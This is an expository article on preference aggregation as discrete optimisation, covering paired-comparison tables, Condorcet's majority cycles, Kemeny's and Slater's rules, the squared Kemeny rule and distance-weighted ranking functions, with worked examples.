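# Preference aggregation as discrete optimisation over paired comparisons

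## Paired comparisons, weighted relations and majority cycles

Preference aggregation combines many opinions about a set of alternatives into a single ranking or choice. The alternatives may be candidates, chess teams, projects or industries, and the opinions may come from voters, match results or a panel of experts. The problem belongs to both social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, and operations research, which applies mathematics to planning and decision-making. One large family of methods first reduces the opinions to paired comparisons, such as how many voters prefer a to b or how often one team beat another, then searches all possible rankings for the one that disagrees least with those comparisons. This is a discrete optimisation problem, which means finding the item with the best numerical value in a finite but often enormous list.

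Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, members of the French Academy of Sciences, compared candidates two at a time in works of 1784 and 1785. Translations of their texts appear in Barnett (2021), *The French Connection*. Borda added up each candidate's votes over all the pairs, while Condorcet used the votes only to find the winner of each pair and then discarded the totals. Much of the later disagreement is about how much a ranking should depend on those totals.

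### From ballots, matches and judgements to a table

A voter who ranks a above b above c makes three paired comparisons: a over b, a over c and b over c. A ranking of n alternatives gives n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four alternatives and 45 for ten. The n × n pairwise comparison matrix counts these comparisons over all voters. Its entry in row i and column j, written r_ij, is the number of voters who prefer i to j.

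The table of pairwise counts does not determine the voters' rankings. Two voters who rank a, b, c and c, b, a produce a table with a 1 in every cell off the diagonal, and so do two voters who rank b, a, c and c, a, b. The first pair of voters puts a and c in first place and the second puts b and c there, so plurality voting, which counts only first places, cannot be computed from the table. The table also doesn't record who voted how. *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method* (2015) points out that any method that starts from the summed results is therefore anonymous, meaning that it treats all voters alike.

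Match results fit the same format, but the cells can record different things. In a team chess match over four boards, a side can win by 4 to 0 or by 2½ to 1½. Csató (2015), in *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament*, defines one table that records only the win (+1), draw (0) or loss (−1), another that records the board score, and a mixture of the two with an adjustable weight. In all of them r_ji = −r_ij, so one number per pair is enough.

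Experts often give ratios. An entry of 3 means that the first alternative is three times as important as the second, and the mirror entry has to be 1/3. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) defines such a matrix as consistent if the ratios multiply correctly along every chain. If an expert puts the first alternative at twice the second, and the second at three times the third, consistency requires the first to be six times the third. An answer of "four times" would make the matrix inconsistent, though the order of the three alternatives would still be clear. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, which brings these tables close to the chess format. Sports records can also become ratios. *An application of incomplete pairwise comparison matrices for ranking top tennis players* (2016) builds its matrix from the matches each player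 won and lost against each other player. The obvious entry is wins divided by losses, but it needs correction when one player has never lost to the other.

All these tables are examples of a weighted binary relation, which is a set of statements of the form "i is better than j", each with a number for its strength. The statements need not be consistent with a ranking or cover every pair. Chebotarev and Shamis use this general form in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*. They interpret r_ij as a measure of the advantage of i over j, similar to goals scored, and require only that r_ij and r_ji are either both present or both missing.

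### Gaps are not ties

Missing entries are common. Someone who must judge ten alternatives may not want to answer 45 questions. The best–worst method, a popular shortcut, requires only comparisons with the best and the worst alternative. Csató and Bozóki count these as 2n − 3 questions, or 17 for ten alternatives. In sport, the gaps arise without anyone choosing them. A Swiss-system chess tournament has a fixed number of rounds, too few for all players to meet, and it pairs players with similar results so far, so many pairs never play.

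A table with missing entries is incomplete, and it calls for a second set of numbers: m_ij, how many times i and j met, or how many voters compared them. Without m_ij a gap looks exactly like a tie. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the possibilities are these:

| Record of i against j | m_ij | r_ij | r_ji | r_ij − r_ji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never met | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One draw | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
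| One win each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One win for i | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is zero in the first three rows. Csató therefore interprets a zero as "undefined" when m_ij is zero and as a lack of preference when m_ij is positive. A draw is evidence that two players are close in strength, whereas players who have never met may differ greatly in strength.

Chebotarev and Shamis give an example with four candidates. One voter prefers candidates 2 and 3 to candidate 4 and knows nothing about candidate 1. Another prefers candidate 1 to candidate 3 and knows nothing about the other two. Together they compare three of the six pairs, once each. If every voter instead ranks every alternative, m_ij equals the number of voters for every pair and can be ignored.

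### Margins, majorities and two kinds of score

The margin of i over j is r_ij − r_ji, the votes for i over j minus the votes for j over i. The majority graph has an arrow from i to j whenever this margin is positive. If every pair has exactly one arrow, the graph is a tournament, named after round-robin competitions without draws. When an odd number of voters rank without ties, the graph is always a tournament because the votes on a pair cannot split evenly.

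An alternative with an arrow to every other one is a Condorcet winner, meaning it would win a two-way vote against any opponent. In Condorcet's first example, 23 of 60 voters put a first, 19 put b first and 18 put c first. The supporters of a all prefer c to b, and the supporters of b all prefer c to a. Of the supporters of c, 16 prefer b to a and 2 prefer a to b. Overall, c beats a by 37 to 23 and b by 41 to 19, while b beats a by 35 to 25. So c is the Condorcet winner although it has the fewest first places, and the ranking c, b, a agrees with all three majorities.

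Two scores summarise an alternative's record over all its pairs. The Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats minus the number that beat it; in the example just given, c has 2, b has 0 and a has −2. The Borda score is the total number of votes it wins over all its paired comparisons, so large victories count for more than narrow ones. Borda's better-known method gives points for places on the ballot and produces the same ranking. A voter who awards 3, 2 and 1 points to three candidates gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, plus one point for appearing on the ballot. In Borda's own example with 21 voters, the candidates' points are 37, 42 and 47 and their votes summed over pairs are 16, 21 and 26, so the totals differ by 21 for each candidate, or one point per ballot.

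Chebotarev and Shamis use the name "Copeland index" for the sum of an alternative's margins in a set of comparisons. With complete data, this sum orders the alternatives exactly as the Borda score does, and it can differ from the number of wins minus losses.

### Condorcet's sixty voters

Condorcet then kept the same numbers of first places and changed the opinions underneath. Barnett gives the passage in English. (It contains a slip: the sentence that divides b's 19 supporters into 17 and 2 has them disagreeing about b and c, but the tallies only come out if the disagreement is about c and a.) In modern form the ballots are:

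| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | a | b | c |
| 17 | b | c | a |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 10 | c | a | b |
| 8 | c | b | a |

The paired tallies follow by adding the right rows.

| Comparison | Votes for | Votes against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 23 + 10 = 33 | 17 + 2 + 8 = 27 | 6 |
| b over c | 23 + 17 + 2 = 42 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 24 |
| c over a | 17 + 10 + 8 = 35 | 23 + 2 = 25 | 10 |

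Of the 60 voters, a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a, which makes a majority cycle. Each voter's own preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only in the totals because each majority is a different set of voters. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, because whichever alternative is ranked first, a majority prefers another one to it.

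A majority cycle can arise with three voters as well as with 60. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) gives the example of three voters who rank the options a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b. A majority of two to one prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Cycles can also occur without voters, as when one chess player beats a second, who beats a third, who beats the first.

Condorcet also counted the possible patterns of majority preference. Three alternatives form three pairs, each of which can go either way, so there are 8 patterns of arrows. Six correspond to the six rankings of the alternatives, and two are cycles. For four alternatives there are 64 patterns and only 24 rankings, and for five there are 1,024 patterns and 120 rankings. The share of patterns that correspond to rankings therefore shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. These proportions don't predict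 how often cycles occur in real elections, where opinions are not random.

Ballots can produce any kind of majority cycle, so a method for combining preferences must handle every possible majority graph. If all voters rank without ties, the margins are all even when the number of voters is even and all odd when it is odd (in the table above they are 6, 24 and 10). *Weighted tournament solutions* (2016) reports that this is the only restriction. A short construction, in the spirit of a theorem that McGarvey proved in 1953, shows why. One voter ranks x first, y second and the others in some order. A second voter ranks the others in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, and their preferences cancel out on every other pair. Together they add 2 to the margin of x over y and change no other margin. Repeating this builds any table of even margins, and starting from one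 extra ballot builds any table of odd ones.

Deciding each pair by majority follows any preference that all the voters share, settles each pair from the voters' opinions about that pair alone, and makes nobody a dictator, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that, with three or more alternatives, no method that returns a ranking for every possible set of ballots can have all three of those properties. The optimisation methods lack the second property, so whether they place a above b can depend on what voters think of c.

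### A cost for every ranking

A ranking without ties is a linear order. It places one of any two alternatives above the other, and it is transitive, meaning that if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. A weak order is also transitive and covers every pair, but it allows ties. There are n! linear orders of n alternatives, where n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Three alternatives have 6, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion.

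If no ranking agrees with every majority, we can look for the one that comes closest. We give each possible ranking a score that measures how badly it disagrees with the table of comparisons, and choose the ranking with the lowest score. Since the list of rankings is finite, a lowest score always exists, even when the majorities form a cycle, although several rankings may share it. We can also measure agreement instead and choose the ranking with the highest score. Chebotarev and Shamis write many known methods in that form. For each ordered pair, they multiply the entry r_ij by a number that depends only on where the ranking places i and j, and they add up the products. In some methods that number depends only on which of the two ranks higher, while in others it grows with the distance between them.

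The approach depends entirely on how it penalises a ranking for disagreeing with voters, and people disagree about which penalty to use. For Condorcet's 60 voters, the ranking a, b, c places a above c, although 35 of them prefer c to a. The penalty could count this as one reversed majority, whatever its size, or it could equal the majority's margin, which is ten. It could instead count every vote that the ranking overrules, as in the rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959. The 27 voters who prefer b to a and the 18 who prefer c to b would then also count, even though they lost their comparisons. It might also matter that a and c are two places apart, since this puts the 35 voters further from getting their way than if the two were neighbours.

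Others reject the search and instead compute a score for each alternative directly from the table, as Borda did, then sort the alternatives by score. This avoids examining n! rankings, and the scores also show how far apart neighbouring alternatives are, which the order alone does not. Chebotarev and Shamis collected a long list of objective functions, tested them on incomplete comparisons, and eventually turned to scores.

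## The case for overruling the fewest votes

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny considered how to combine several experts' rankings of the same alternatives into one consensus ranking. He proposed defining a distance between rankings and finding the ranking closest to those of the experts. His distance, now usually called the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs that two rankings place in opposite order. The rankings a, b, c and b, c, a are at distance 2 because they disagree about a and b and about a and c, but agree that b is above c. The distance is also the number of swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. In this example, a moves down past b, then past c. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace the use of this distance back to 1750.

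Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. Each unit of distance is one voter overruled on one pair, so the rule overrules as few votes as possible. In *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, Peters (2026) describes it as probably the most famous way of combining rankings. Finding the ranking is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

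### Three equivalent calculations

Suppose v voters rank n alternatives, and r_ij of them prefer i to j. A ranking that places i above j agrees with r_ij voters on that pair and overrules the other r_ji. The two counts add up to v. Adding over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives

total agreement + total distance = v × n(n − 1)/2.

The right-hand side is the same for every ranking, so the ranking with the smallest total distance also has the largest total agreement. If the rows and columns of the table of counts follow the order of the ranking, the total agreement is the sum of the entries above the diagonal. The linear ordering problem is to find the order of the rows and columns that makes this sum as large as possible. Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026), in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, use the identity to show that Kemeny's rule is a special case of the linear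 ordering problem. The general problem allows any weights in the table, not just counts from ballots.

The third calculation uses the margins. On every pair, a ranking has to overrule at least the smaller of the two counts. If it follows the majority, it overrules only those voters. If it reverses the majority, it overrules the larger count, which equals the smaller count plus the margin. Therefore

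total distance = sum of the smaller counts + sum of the reversed margins.

The first sum depends only on the ballots, so Kemeny's rule minimises the second. This is the feedback arc set problem, the problem of finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves a graph without cycles. Here the weight of an arrow is its margin. The arrows that a ranking reverses always form a set whose reversal removes all cycles, because every arrow then points down the ranking. Conversely, if reversing some set of arrows removes all cycles, the alternatives can be ranked so that every arrow then points down the ranking, and this ranking reverses no arrow outside the set.

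In Condorcet's example, 60 voters have majority preferences that form a cycle. The minorities in the three paired comparisons are 27, 18 and 25 votes, so every ranking overrules at least 70 votes.

| Ranking | Votes followed | Votes overruled | Reversed margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 104 | 76 | 6 |
| a, b, c | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| b, a, c | 94 | 86 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| c, a, b | 86 | 94 | 24 |
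| c, b, a | 80 | 100 | 6 + 24 = 30 |
| a, c, b | 76 | 104 | 10 + 24 = 34 |

The Kemeny ranking is b, c, a. It reverses only the narrowest majority, the 33 to 27 for a over b. The total of 76 also follows from the ballots. The 23 voters with a, b, c and the 10 with c, a, b are at distance 2, the 8 with c, b, a and the 2 with b, a, c are at distance 1, and the other 17 are at distance 0.

### Why this distance?

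Kemeny listed conditions that a reasonable distance between rankings should meet and showed that only one distance meets them all. The proof appeared in a later book with Laurie Snell. Can and Storcken restate the conditions. The distance must be a metric, which means that it is never negative, is zero only between identical rankings, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third ranking. Betweenness applies when one ranking lies between two others, meaning that it keeps every preference on which they agree. Its distances to the other two must then add up to the distance between them. Neutrality means that renaming the alternatives doesn't change the distance. Reducibility means that deleting alternatives that both rankings place identically at the top or the bottom doesn't change it either. Normalisation only fixes the unit.

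Can and Storcken found a short proof for rankings without ties. By neutrality, swapping first and second place always moves a ranking the same distance, s, whichever alternatives stand there, and swapping second and third place always moves it the same distance, t. One path from x, y, z to z, y, x goes through y, x, z and y, z, x, and has length s + t + s. Another goes through x, z, y and z, x, y, and has length t + s + t. By betweenness, both sums equal the distance from x, y, z to z, y, x, so s = t. In longer rankings the same argument applies to any three consecutive places. Every swap of neighbours therefore moves a ranking the same distance, and the distance between two rankings must be proportional to the number of swaps. The proof never uses reducibility, so Kemeny didn't need that condition. The others are all necessary. For example, a distance that counts disagreements about one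 favourite alternative twice fails only neutrality, and a distance of 1 between any two different rankings fails only betweenness.

Critics object to the result s = t because it makes a disagreement about first and second place count no more than one about ninth and tenth. Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, consider this wrong for a search engine, where the order of the top pages matters most. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*, use other axioms to derive distances that can give more weight to the top of a list or account for how similar two candidates are.

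Gilbert and colleagues count disagreements about larger sets as well as pairs. Two rankings disagree about a set if they rank different members of it highest. If we count sets of two and three, swapping the top two of x, y, z creates two disagreements and swapping the bottom two creates one. The two routes of adjacent swaps to z, y, x then total 5 and 4, so betweenness fails. It must fail for any neutral distance that gives top swaps more weight than bottom swaps.

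They apply it to an example from Baldiga and Green (2013), in which 49 voters rank a, b, c, another 48 rank c, b, a, and 3 rank b, c, a. Here b is the Condorcet winner, beating a by 51 to 49 and c by 52 to 48. Kemeny's rule gives b, c, a, although only 3 of the 100 voters put b first. The setwise rule chooses a, b, c, with 201 disagreements. This result rewards a for its 49 first places, but 51 voters rank a last, and the reverse ranking, c, b, a, has 202 disagreements, only one more. The setwise result is hard to call a clear improvement for an election, though it may well be one for a page of search results.

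Someone who accepts all the conditions still has to decide how to use the distance. Kemeny offered two possibilities by analogy with statistics and left the choice open. The median ranking minimises the sum of the distances to the voters' rankings, and the mean ranking minimises the sum of the squared distances. The median is now called Kemeny's rule, and Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, did much to settle the choice in its favour. They thought axioms for a distance were beside the point because the important properties belong to the decision rule.

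### The most likely true order

One argument for the median requires no axioms about voting, but it assumes that there is a correct ordering for the voters to find. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young distinguishes two views of why people disagree. They may have different values, so that the group needs a fair compromise, or they may be judging the same facts imperfectly, so that the group should look for the ordering most likely to be correct. The eighteenth-century founders of voting theory held the second view. In 1988 Young interpreted Condorcet's work this way and showed that, under simple assumptions about error, it leads to Kemeny's rule.

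Assume that a true ranking exists and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. Assume also that the judgements are independent, both between voters and between pairs. If some ranking T is the true one, each vote that agrees with T had probability p and each vote against it had probability 1 − p. Let T agree with A votes and contradict D. The probability of the whole set of votes is then

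p^A × (1 − p)^D = p^(A + D) × ((1 − p)/p)^D.

The sum A + D is the total number of pairwise votes, which is the same for every T. Since p is above one half, (1 − p)/p is below 1, and the expression is largest when D is smallest. D is the total Kendall tau distance from T to the ballots, which the Kemeny ranking minimises. The Kemeny ranking is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate, the ranking that, if true, would make the observed votes most probable.

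Finding this ranking doesn't require knowing p, but how much confidence it deserves depends on p. For the 60 voters, the ranking b, c, a agrees with four more votes than the ranking a, b, c, so the votes are (p/(1 − p))^4 times as probable under b, c, a. This ratio is about 5 if p is 0.6 but only 1.17 if p is 0.51.

The derivation has a small gap because independent judgements can contradict each other. A voter might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no ballot can express. The usual fix is to discard such cases and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. The probability of a ballot is then proportional to (1 − p)/p raised to the power of its distance from the true ranking. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. The discarded share is the same whichever ranking is true, so the conclusion still holds.

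The assumption of equal error is harder to defend. People presumably find it easier to tell the best alternative from the worst than from the second best. Suppose that voters are right 60% of the time about neighbours in the true ranking and 70% of the time about alternatives two places apart. The most likely ranking for Condorcet's voters is then b, a, c, and the votes are about 13 times as probable under it as under b, c, a. This is because b beats c by 42 to 18, and such a large majority is more likely if b and c are two places apart. A fairly modest change in the assumed error rates therefore produces a ranking that reverses two of the three majorities. Independence between voters is doubtful too, since people who have read the same report are likely to make the same mistakes.

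Maximum likelihood can also justify other rules. Gilbert and colleagues show that their setwise rule is the maximum likelihood estimate if the probability of a ballot falls exponentially with its setwise distance from the true order. The same reasoning works for any neutral distance, and for its square, if the errors have the matching form. So Young's derivation supports Kemeny's rule to the extent that voters' errors follow the Mallows model, which can in principle be checked against data where the true order is known.

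### Committees that agree separately and together

Young and Levenglick did not assume a true ranking. They started from a property of Borda's method. If two committees use the same rule separately and reach the same result, pooling their ballots should not change it. Because a rule may return several tied rankings, the full condition is that whenever the two committees' sets of rankings overlap, the pooled ballots should produce exactly the rankings in the overlap. They called this consistency, and later authors usually call it reinforcement.

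For rules that choose only a winner, this property conflicts with Condorcet's principle that an alternative which beats every other should win. Suppose the first committee is Condorcet's 60 voters, from whom Kemeny's rule elects b. In a second committee of 12, 8 members rank b, a, c and 4 rank a, b, c. There b beats a by 8 to 4 and c by 12 to 0, so b wins. But among all 72 voters, a beats both b and c by 37 to 35, so Condorcet's principle requires a to win even though each committee elected b. The same conflict arises under any other rule, because whichever alternative it elects from the first committee, a majority there prefers another one, and a suitable second committee can be found. Young and Levenglick prove in general that no rule for choosing winners can combine the two properties when there are at least three alternatives.

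They avoided the problem by asking for a ranking instead of a winner. Both committees in the example put b first, but the Kemeny ranking is b, c, a for the first and b, a, c for the second. Reinforcement for rankings applies only when the committees share a whole ranking, so the joint ranking of a, b, c does not violate it. Whether this solves the problem or only redefines it depends on what the committees are for. A member who cares only about the winner will still find it strange that a wins the joint vote when both committees put b first.

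Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 1978, states that Kemeny's rule is the only rule for producing rankings that satisfies three conditions:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike, so renaming them on the ballots renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
- Reinforcement, in the form just given for whole rankings.
- The Condorcet condition: if a majority prefers i to j, no chosen ranking places j immediately above i. If i and j tie, a ranking with i immediately above j is chosen exactly when the ranking with the two swapped is chosen.

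Kemeny's rule qualifies. It is neutral because it does not use the alternatives' names. If a ranking places j immediately above i when a majority prefers i, swapping the two reduces the total distance to the ballots by the margin and affects no other pair, so the ranking was not the best one. If i and j tie, the swap leaves the distance unchanged. The rule satisfies reinforcement because a ranking that minimises the distance to each committee's ballots also minimises the sum of the two distances, and any other ranking with the same sum must also minimise each distance.

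The hard part is showing that no other rule qualifies. Young and Levenglick begin by proving that the result can depend only on the margins. Their argument uses two groups of voters with identical margins and a third group with exactly opposite margins. Combining either of the first two groups with the third gives ties on every pair, so the Condorcet condition makes all rankings winners. Pooling all three groups therefore adds a completely tied electorate, the second and third groups, to the first, and by reinforcement the result is the first group's. By the same reasoning it is also the second group's, so the first two groups must have the same result.

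Each electorate therefore becomes a point in a space with one coordinate for each pair's margin. Combining two electorates that choose the same ranking gives another that chooses it, so the points at which a given ranking wins form a convex region, and flat boundaries separate these regions. For two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours, the Condorcet condition puts the boundary where that pair's margin is zero, as in Kemeny's rule. For rankings that differ in more places, a boundary could give some pairs more weight than others. Young and Levenglick rule this out with a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by the same margin. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the table of margins unchanged, so either all three of the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b win or none of them does. The pairs therefore have equal weight, and the boundaries are those of Kemeny's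 rule.

The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states. The Condorcet condition need only apply to an alternative that ties with every other one, which must then be free to stand anywhere in the ranking. Only three rules satisfy this weaker condition together with neutrality and reinforcement: Kemeny's rule, its exact reverse, and the rule that always declares all rankings tied.

The theorem will mainly persuade people who already want a rule to respect pairwise majorities, since that is what distinguishes Kemeny's rule. Reinforcement and neutrality are not demanding for rankings. Any rule that assigns a penalty to each combination of ballot and result, and then minimises the total penalty, satisfies reinforcement, and Gilbert and colleagues note that their setwise rule does too.

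### The 51% bloc and the squared rule

Majorities can be too powerful. If 51% of voters submit identical ballots, they form the majority on every pair, so the majority graph has no cycle and the Kemeny ranking matches their ballot exactly. The other 49% have no influence, even on the order of low-ranked alternatives that the 51% may hardly care about.

Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, accept this in elections and in the search for a true order, but give examples where this behaviour makes the rule unusable. A traveller on a booking site might want to sort hotels with a weight of 60% on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location. Kemeny's rule sorts them by price alone, though the traveller presumably wanted good reviews to make up for a slightly higher price. University rankings that combine several criteria have the same problem. So does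 a hiring committee that must rank applicants without knowing who will accept an offer, if it wants the list to reflect the range of interests in the department.

Their remedy is Kemeny's other proposal, the mean ranking, which had received almost no attention since 1959 and which they call the squared Kemeny rule. It selects the ranking with the smallest sum of squared distances to the ballots, with each square multiplied by the ballot's weight. Squaring heavily penalises leaving any voter very far from the result, because one voter at distance 10 adds as much to the sum as 100 voters at distance 1.

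Suppose two ballots disagree on d pairs, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. If a compromise ranking keeps every pair on which they agree and is at distance x from the first, it is at distance d − x from the second. Kemeny's rule minimises wx + (1 − w)(d − x). This is linear in x, so the minimum is at one end and the result is the heavier ballot. The squared rule minimises wx² + (1 − w)(d − x)², which is lowest at x = (1 − w)d, rounded to a whole number. The result then matches the first ballot on about a share w of the disputed pairs.

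Lederer and colleagues tried this on six hotels in New Haven, whose rankings by price and by user score disagree on 10 pairs. With a weight of 70% on price, the squared rule agrees with the price ranking on 7 of those pairs and with the user-score ranking on 3. Each additional 10 percentage points of weight on price switches one more pair to the price ranking's order.

With more than two ballots, the contrast between median and mean is easiest to see when the ballots lie along a line. In one of their examples, a ballot's position is the number of swaps separating it from a, b, c, d, e. The voters are split into 30% who rank a, b, c, d, e (position 0); 30% who rank b, c, a, d, e (position 2); 10% who rank b, c, d, e, a (position 4); and 30% who rank e, d, c, b, a (position 10). The median is 2 and the mean is 4, so Kemeny's rule chooses b, c, a, d, e and the squared rule chooses b, c, d, e,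 a. If the last group moved to position 7, the mean would fall to about 3 and the squared rule would choose b, c, d, a, e, while the median and Kemeny's choice would stay the same.

The squared rule also has a theorem that closely resembles Young and Levenglick's. Lederer and colleagues prove that it is the only rule satisfying neutrality, reinforcement, proportionality for two ballots as described above, and continuity, which requires that a large enough group can overrule any other. (They don't know whether neutrality and continuity are needed.) The choice between Kemeny's median and mean therefore depends on one condition: whether a majority should decide each pair, which gives the median, or influence should be proportional to weight, which gives the mean.

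Proportionality is only approximate once there are many different ballots. Let D be the largest possible distance, n(n − 1)/2, and let one ranking have weight w. The other ballots are at most D away from that ranking, so returning it gives a weighted sum of squared distances of at most (1 − w)D². If the squared rule, which minimises this sum, returns a ranking at distance x instead, the sum is at least wx². So x can be at most D multiplied by the square root of (1 − w)/w. A weight of 80% therefore guarantees a result within half the maximum distance, but a weight of 51% guarantees only 98% of the maximum. The paper's exact worst cases for six alternatives are better than this bound, and the distance falls roughly in a straight line as the weight grows. In the paper's simulations, 75% of the ballots came from one cluster of opinion and 25% from another. Kemeny's rule placed the result inside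 the larger cluster, and the squared rule placed it between the two.

The drawback of the squared rule is that majorities can lose. If 60% of voters rank a, b, c and 40% rank b, c, a, the rule returns b, a, c, although 60% of voters put a first. This may be a sensible compromise for a list of hotels, but in an election for a single post it would be hard to defend to the supporters of a. The two rules sometimes agree, however. For Condorcet's 60 voters, both select b, c, a, which has a squared total of 142, against 162 for the runner-up, b, a, c.

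The squared rule also cannot be computed from the table of paired comparisons alone. The ballots a, b, c and c, b, a give the same evenly split table as b, a, c and c, a, b, so Kemeny's rule ties all six rankings in both cases. The squared rule selects the four rankings that neither voter submitted, and these differ between the two cases. It therefore can't be used for chess results or an expert's ratios, which don't come from ballots.

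## The case for counting reversed majorities, or how far they are reversed

Kemeny's rule counts votes, which makes sense when there are many votes on each pair. But two chess teams may meet only once, and the table may then show only the winner. Patrick Slater worked with data of this kind from psychological experiments in 1961. Nurmi (2014), in *Are We Done with Preference Rankings?*, explains that each subject chose one object from every pair in a set. Slater wanted to know whether the choices seemed to come from a single ranking. The standard technique counted cycles of three objects. Slater instead looked for the ranking that disagreed with the fewest choices, and used the number of disagreements as a measure of inconsistency.

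Social choice theorists later applied the idea to majorities. Slater's rule selects the ranking that reverses the fewest majorities, whatever their margins. It selects the same rankings as Kemeny's rule if every pair has exactly one result, but the two rules can differ when pairs have several results.

### Why ignore the margins?

In Condorcet's cycle of 60 voters, the rankings (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b) each reverse one majority, so Slater's rule ties them. Kemeny's rule separates them because the majorities they reverse have margins of 10, 6 and 24 respectively.

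Ignoring the size of the margins seems wasteful when they come from voters who all judged every pair. The case for ignoring it is stronger when the margins come from contests. Suppose two animals that share a feeding place fight twenty times and one wins every fight, while another pair fights only once. The first pair's margin is twenty times the second's, mostly because the first pair met more often. Slater's rule gives both pairs the same weight.

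Researchers who study animal dominance often use a two-step version, which first minimises the number of pairs that contradict the ranking, then minimises the total difference in rank within those pairs without increasing the number of such pairs. *A Social Network Approach Reveals Associations between Mouse Social Dominance* calls this the most common way to rank individual animals. *The Role of Grunt Calls in the Social Dominance Hierarchy* applies it to white-lipped peccaries, which are pig-like animals. The loser of each encounter was the animal that fled, moved away or lowered its head.

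In sport and in studies of academic hiring, this method is usually called minimum-violation ranking. Some versions count violations by individual result instead of by majority, so if two teams play five times, a ranking can violate up to five results. Minimising violations then treats each result as a vote and minimises the number of votes overruled, as Kemeny's rule does.

### Charging more for a longer reversal

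These counts all treat a win by the second-ranked player over the first the same as a win by the twentieth over the first. In 1975 Mark Thompson proposed ranking players by maximum likelihood, assuming that the chance of one player beating another depends only on the difference in their ranks. If the better player's chance of winning grows with that difference, an upset between distant players is stronger evidence against the ranking than an upset between neighbours.

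The simplest penalty of this kind multiplies each overruled vote by how many places apart the two alternatives are ranked, then adds the results. In the ranking b, a, c, the 33 voters who prefer a to b and the 35 who prefer c to a are each overruled by one place, and the 18 who prefer c to b by two. The penalty is 33 + 35 + 2 × 18 = 104. The ranking b, c, a has a penalty of 18 + 25 + 2 × 33 = 109.

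| Ranking | Majorities reversed | Votes overruled | Votes overruled × places |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c | 2 | 86 | 104 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 76 | 109 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 80 | 115 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 100 | 125 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 104 | 131 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 94 | 136 |

The distance-weighted rule selects b, a, c, which reverses two of the three majorities. The Kemeny ranking (b, c, a) loses because it puts a two places below b, although 33 of the 60 voters prefer a to b.

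Whether we count overruled votes or reversed margins matters here, though it doesn't with Kemeny's rule. If we multiply only the reversed margins by distance, b, c, a has a penalty of 2 × 6 = 12 and b, a, c has a penalty of 6 + 10 = 16, so the Kemeny ranking, b, c, a, wins again. If we count each reversed majority as 1 and multiply by distance, all six rankings tie with a penalty of 2.

### Six functions and a different idea

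In the common form that Chebotarev and Shamis use, many of these rules choose the ranking that maximises

sum over all i and j of r_ij × C(position of i, position of j).

This is a quadratic assignment problem, in which the value of a solution depends on the places assigned to pairs of items. The function C determines how much each recorded vote or win adds to the ranking's value. An alternative's position here is the number of alternatives below it minus the number above it, so a higher number is better. Neighbours then differ by 2 instead of 1, which doubles every distance but doesn't change which ranking is best.

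| Function | For each vote the ranking follows | For each vote it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | gains 1 | loses 1 |
| C2 | gains 1 | nothing |
| C3 | nothing | loses 1 |
| C4 | gains the distance | loses the distance |
| C5 | gains the distance | nothing |
| C6 | nothing | loses the distance |

C1 rewards agreement and penalises disagreement, C2 only rewards agreement, and C3 only penalises disagreement. When rankings cannot contain ties, all three select the same ones, even if comparisons are missing, because the followed and overruled votes still add up to a fixed total. These functions give Kemeny's rule if the table contains votes, and Slater's if it contains only a 1 for the winner of each majority.

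C4, C5 and C6 make the same distinction but measure distance. C6 is the quantity in the last column of the earlier table, and Chebotarev and Shamis credit it to Thompson and to Hubert (1976). C5, which Kano and Sakamoto proposed in 1983, is higher when a ranking puts winners far above losers, and it ignores upsets. C4 is the sum of the rank differences in contests that agree with the ranking, minus the sum in the upsets. Crow (1990) called this the net difference in ranks and derived it in *Ranking paired contestants* by replacing Thompson's likelihood with a linear approximation.

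Crow also proposed rules that balance upsets instead of minimising them. An upset counts as a "win above" for the alternative that beats one ranked above it, and as a "loss below" for the one it beats. Many wins above suggest that an alternative is ranked too low, and many losses below suggest that it is ranked too high. The basic rule takes the absolute difference between the two counts for each alternative and selects the ranking with the smallest total.

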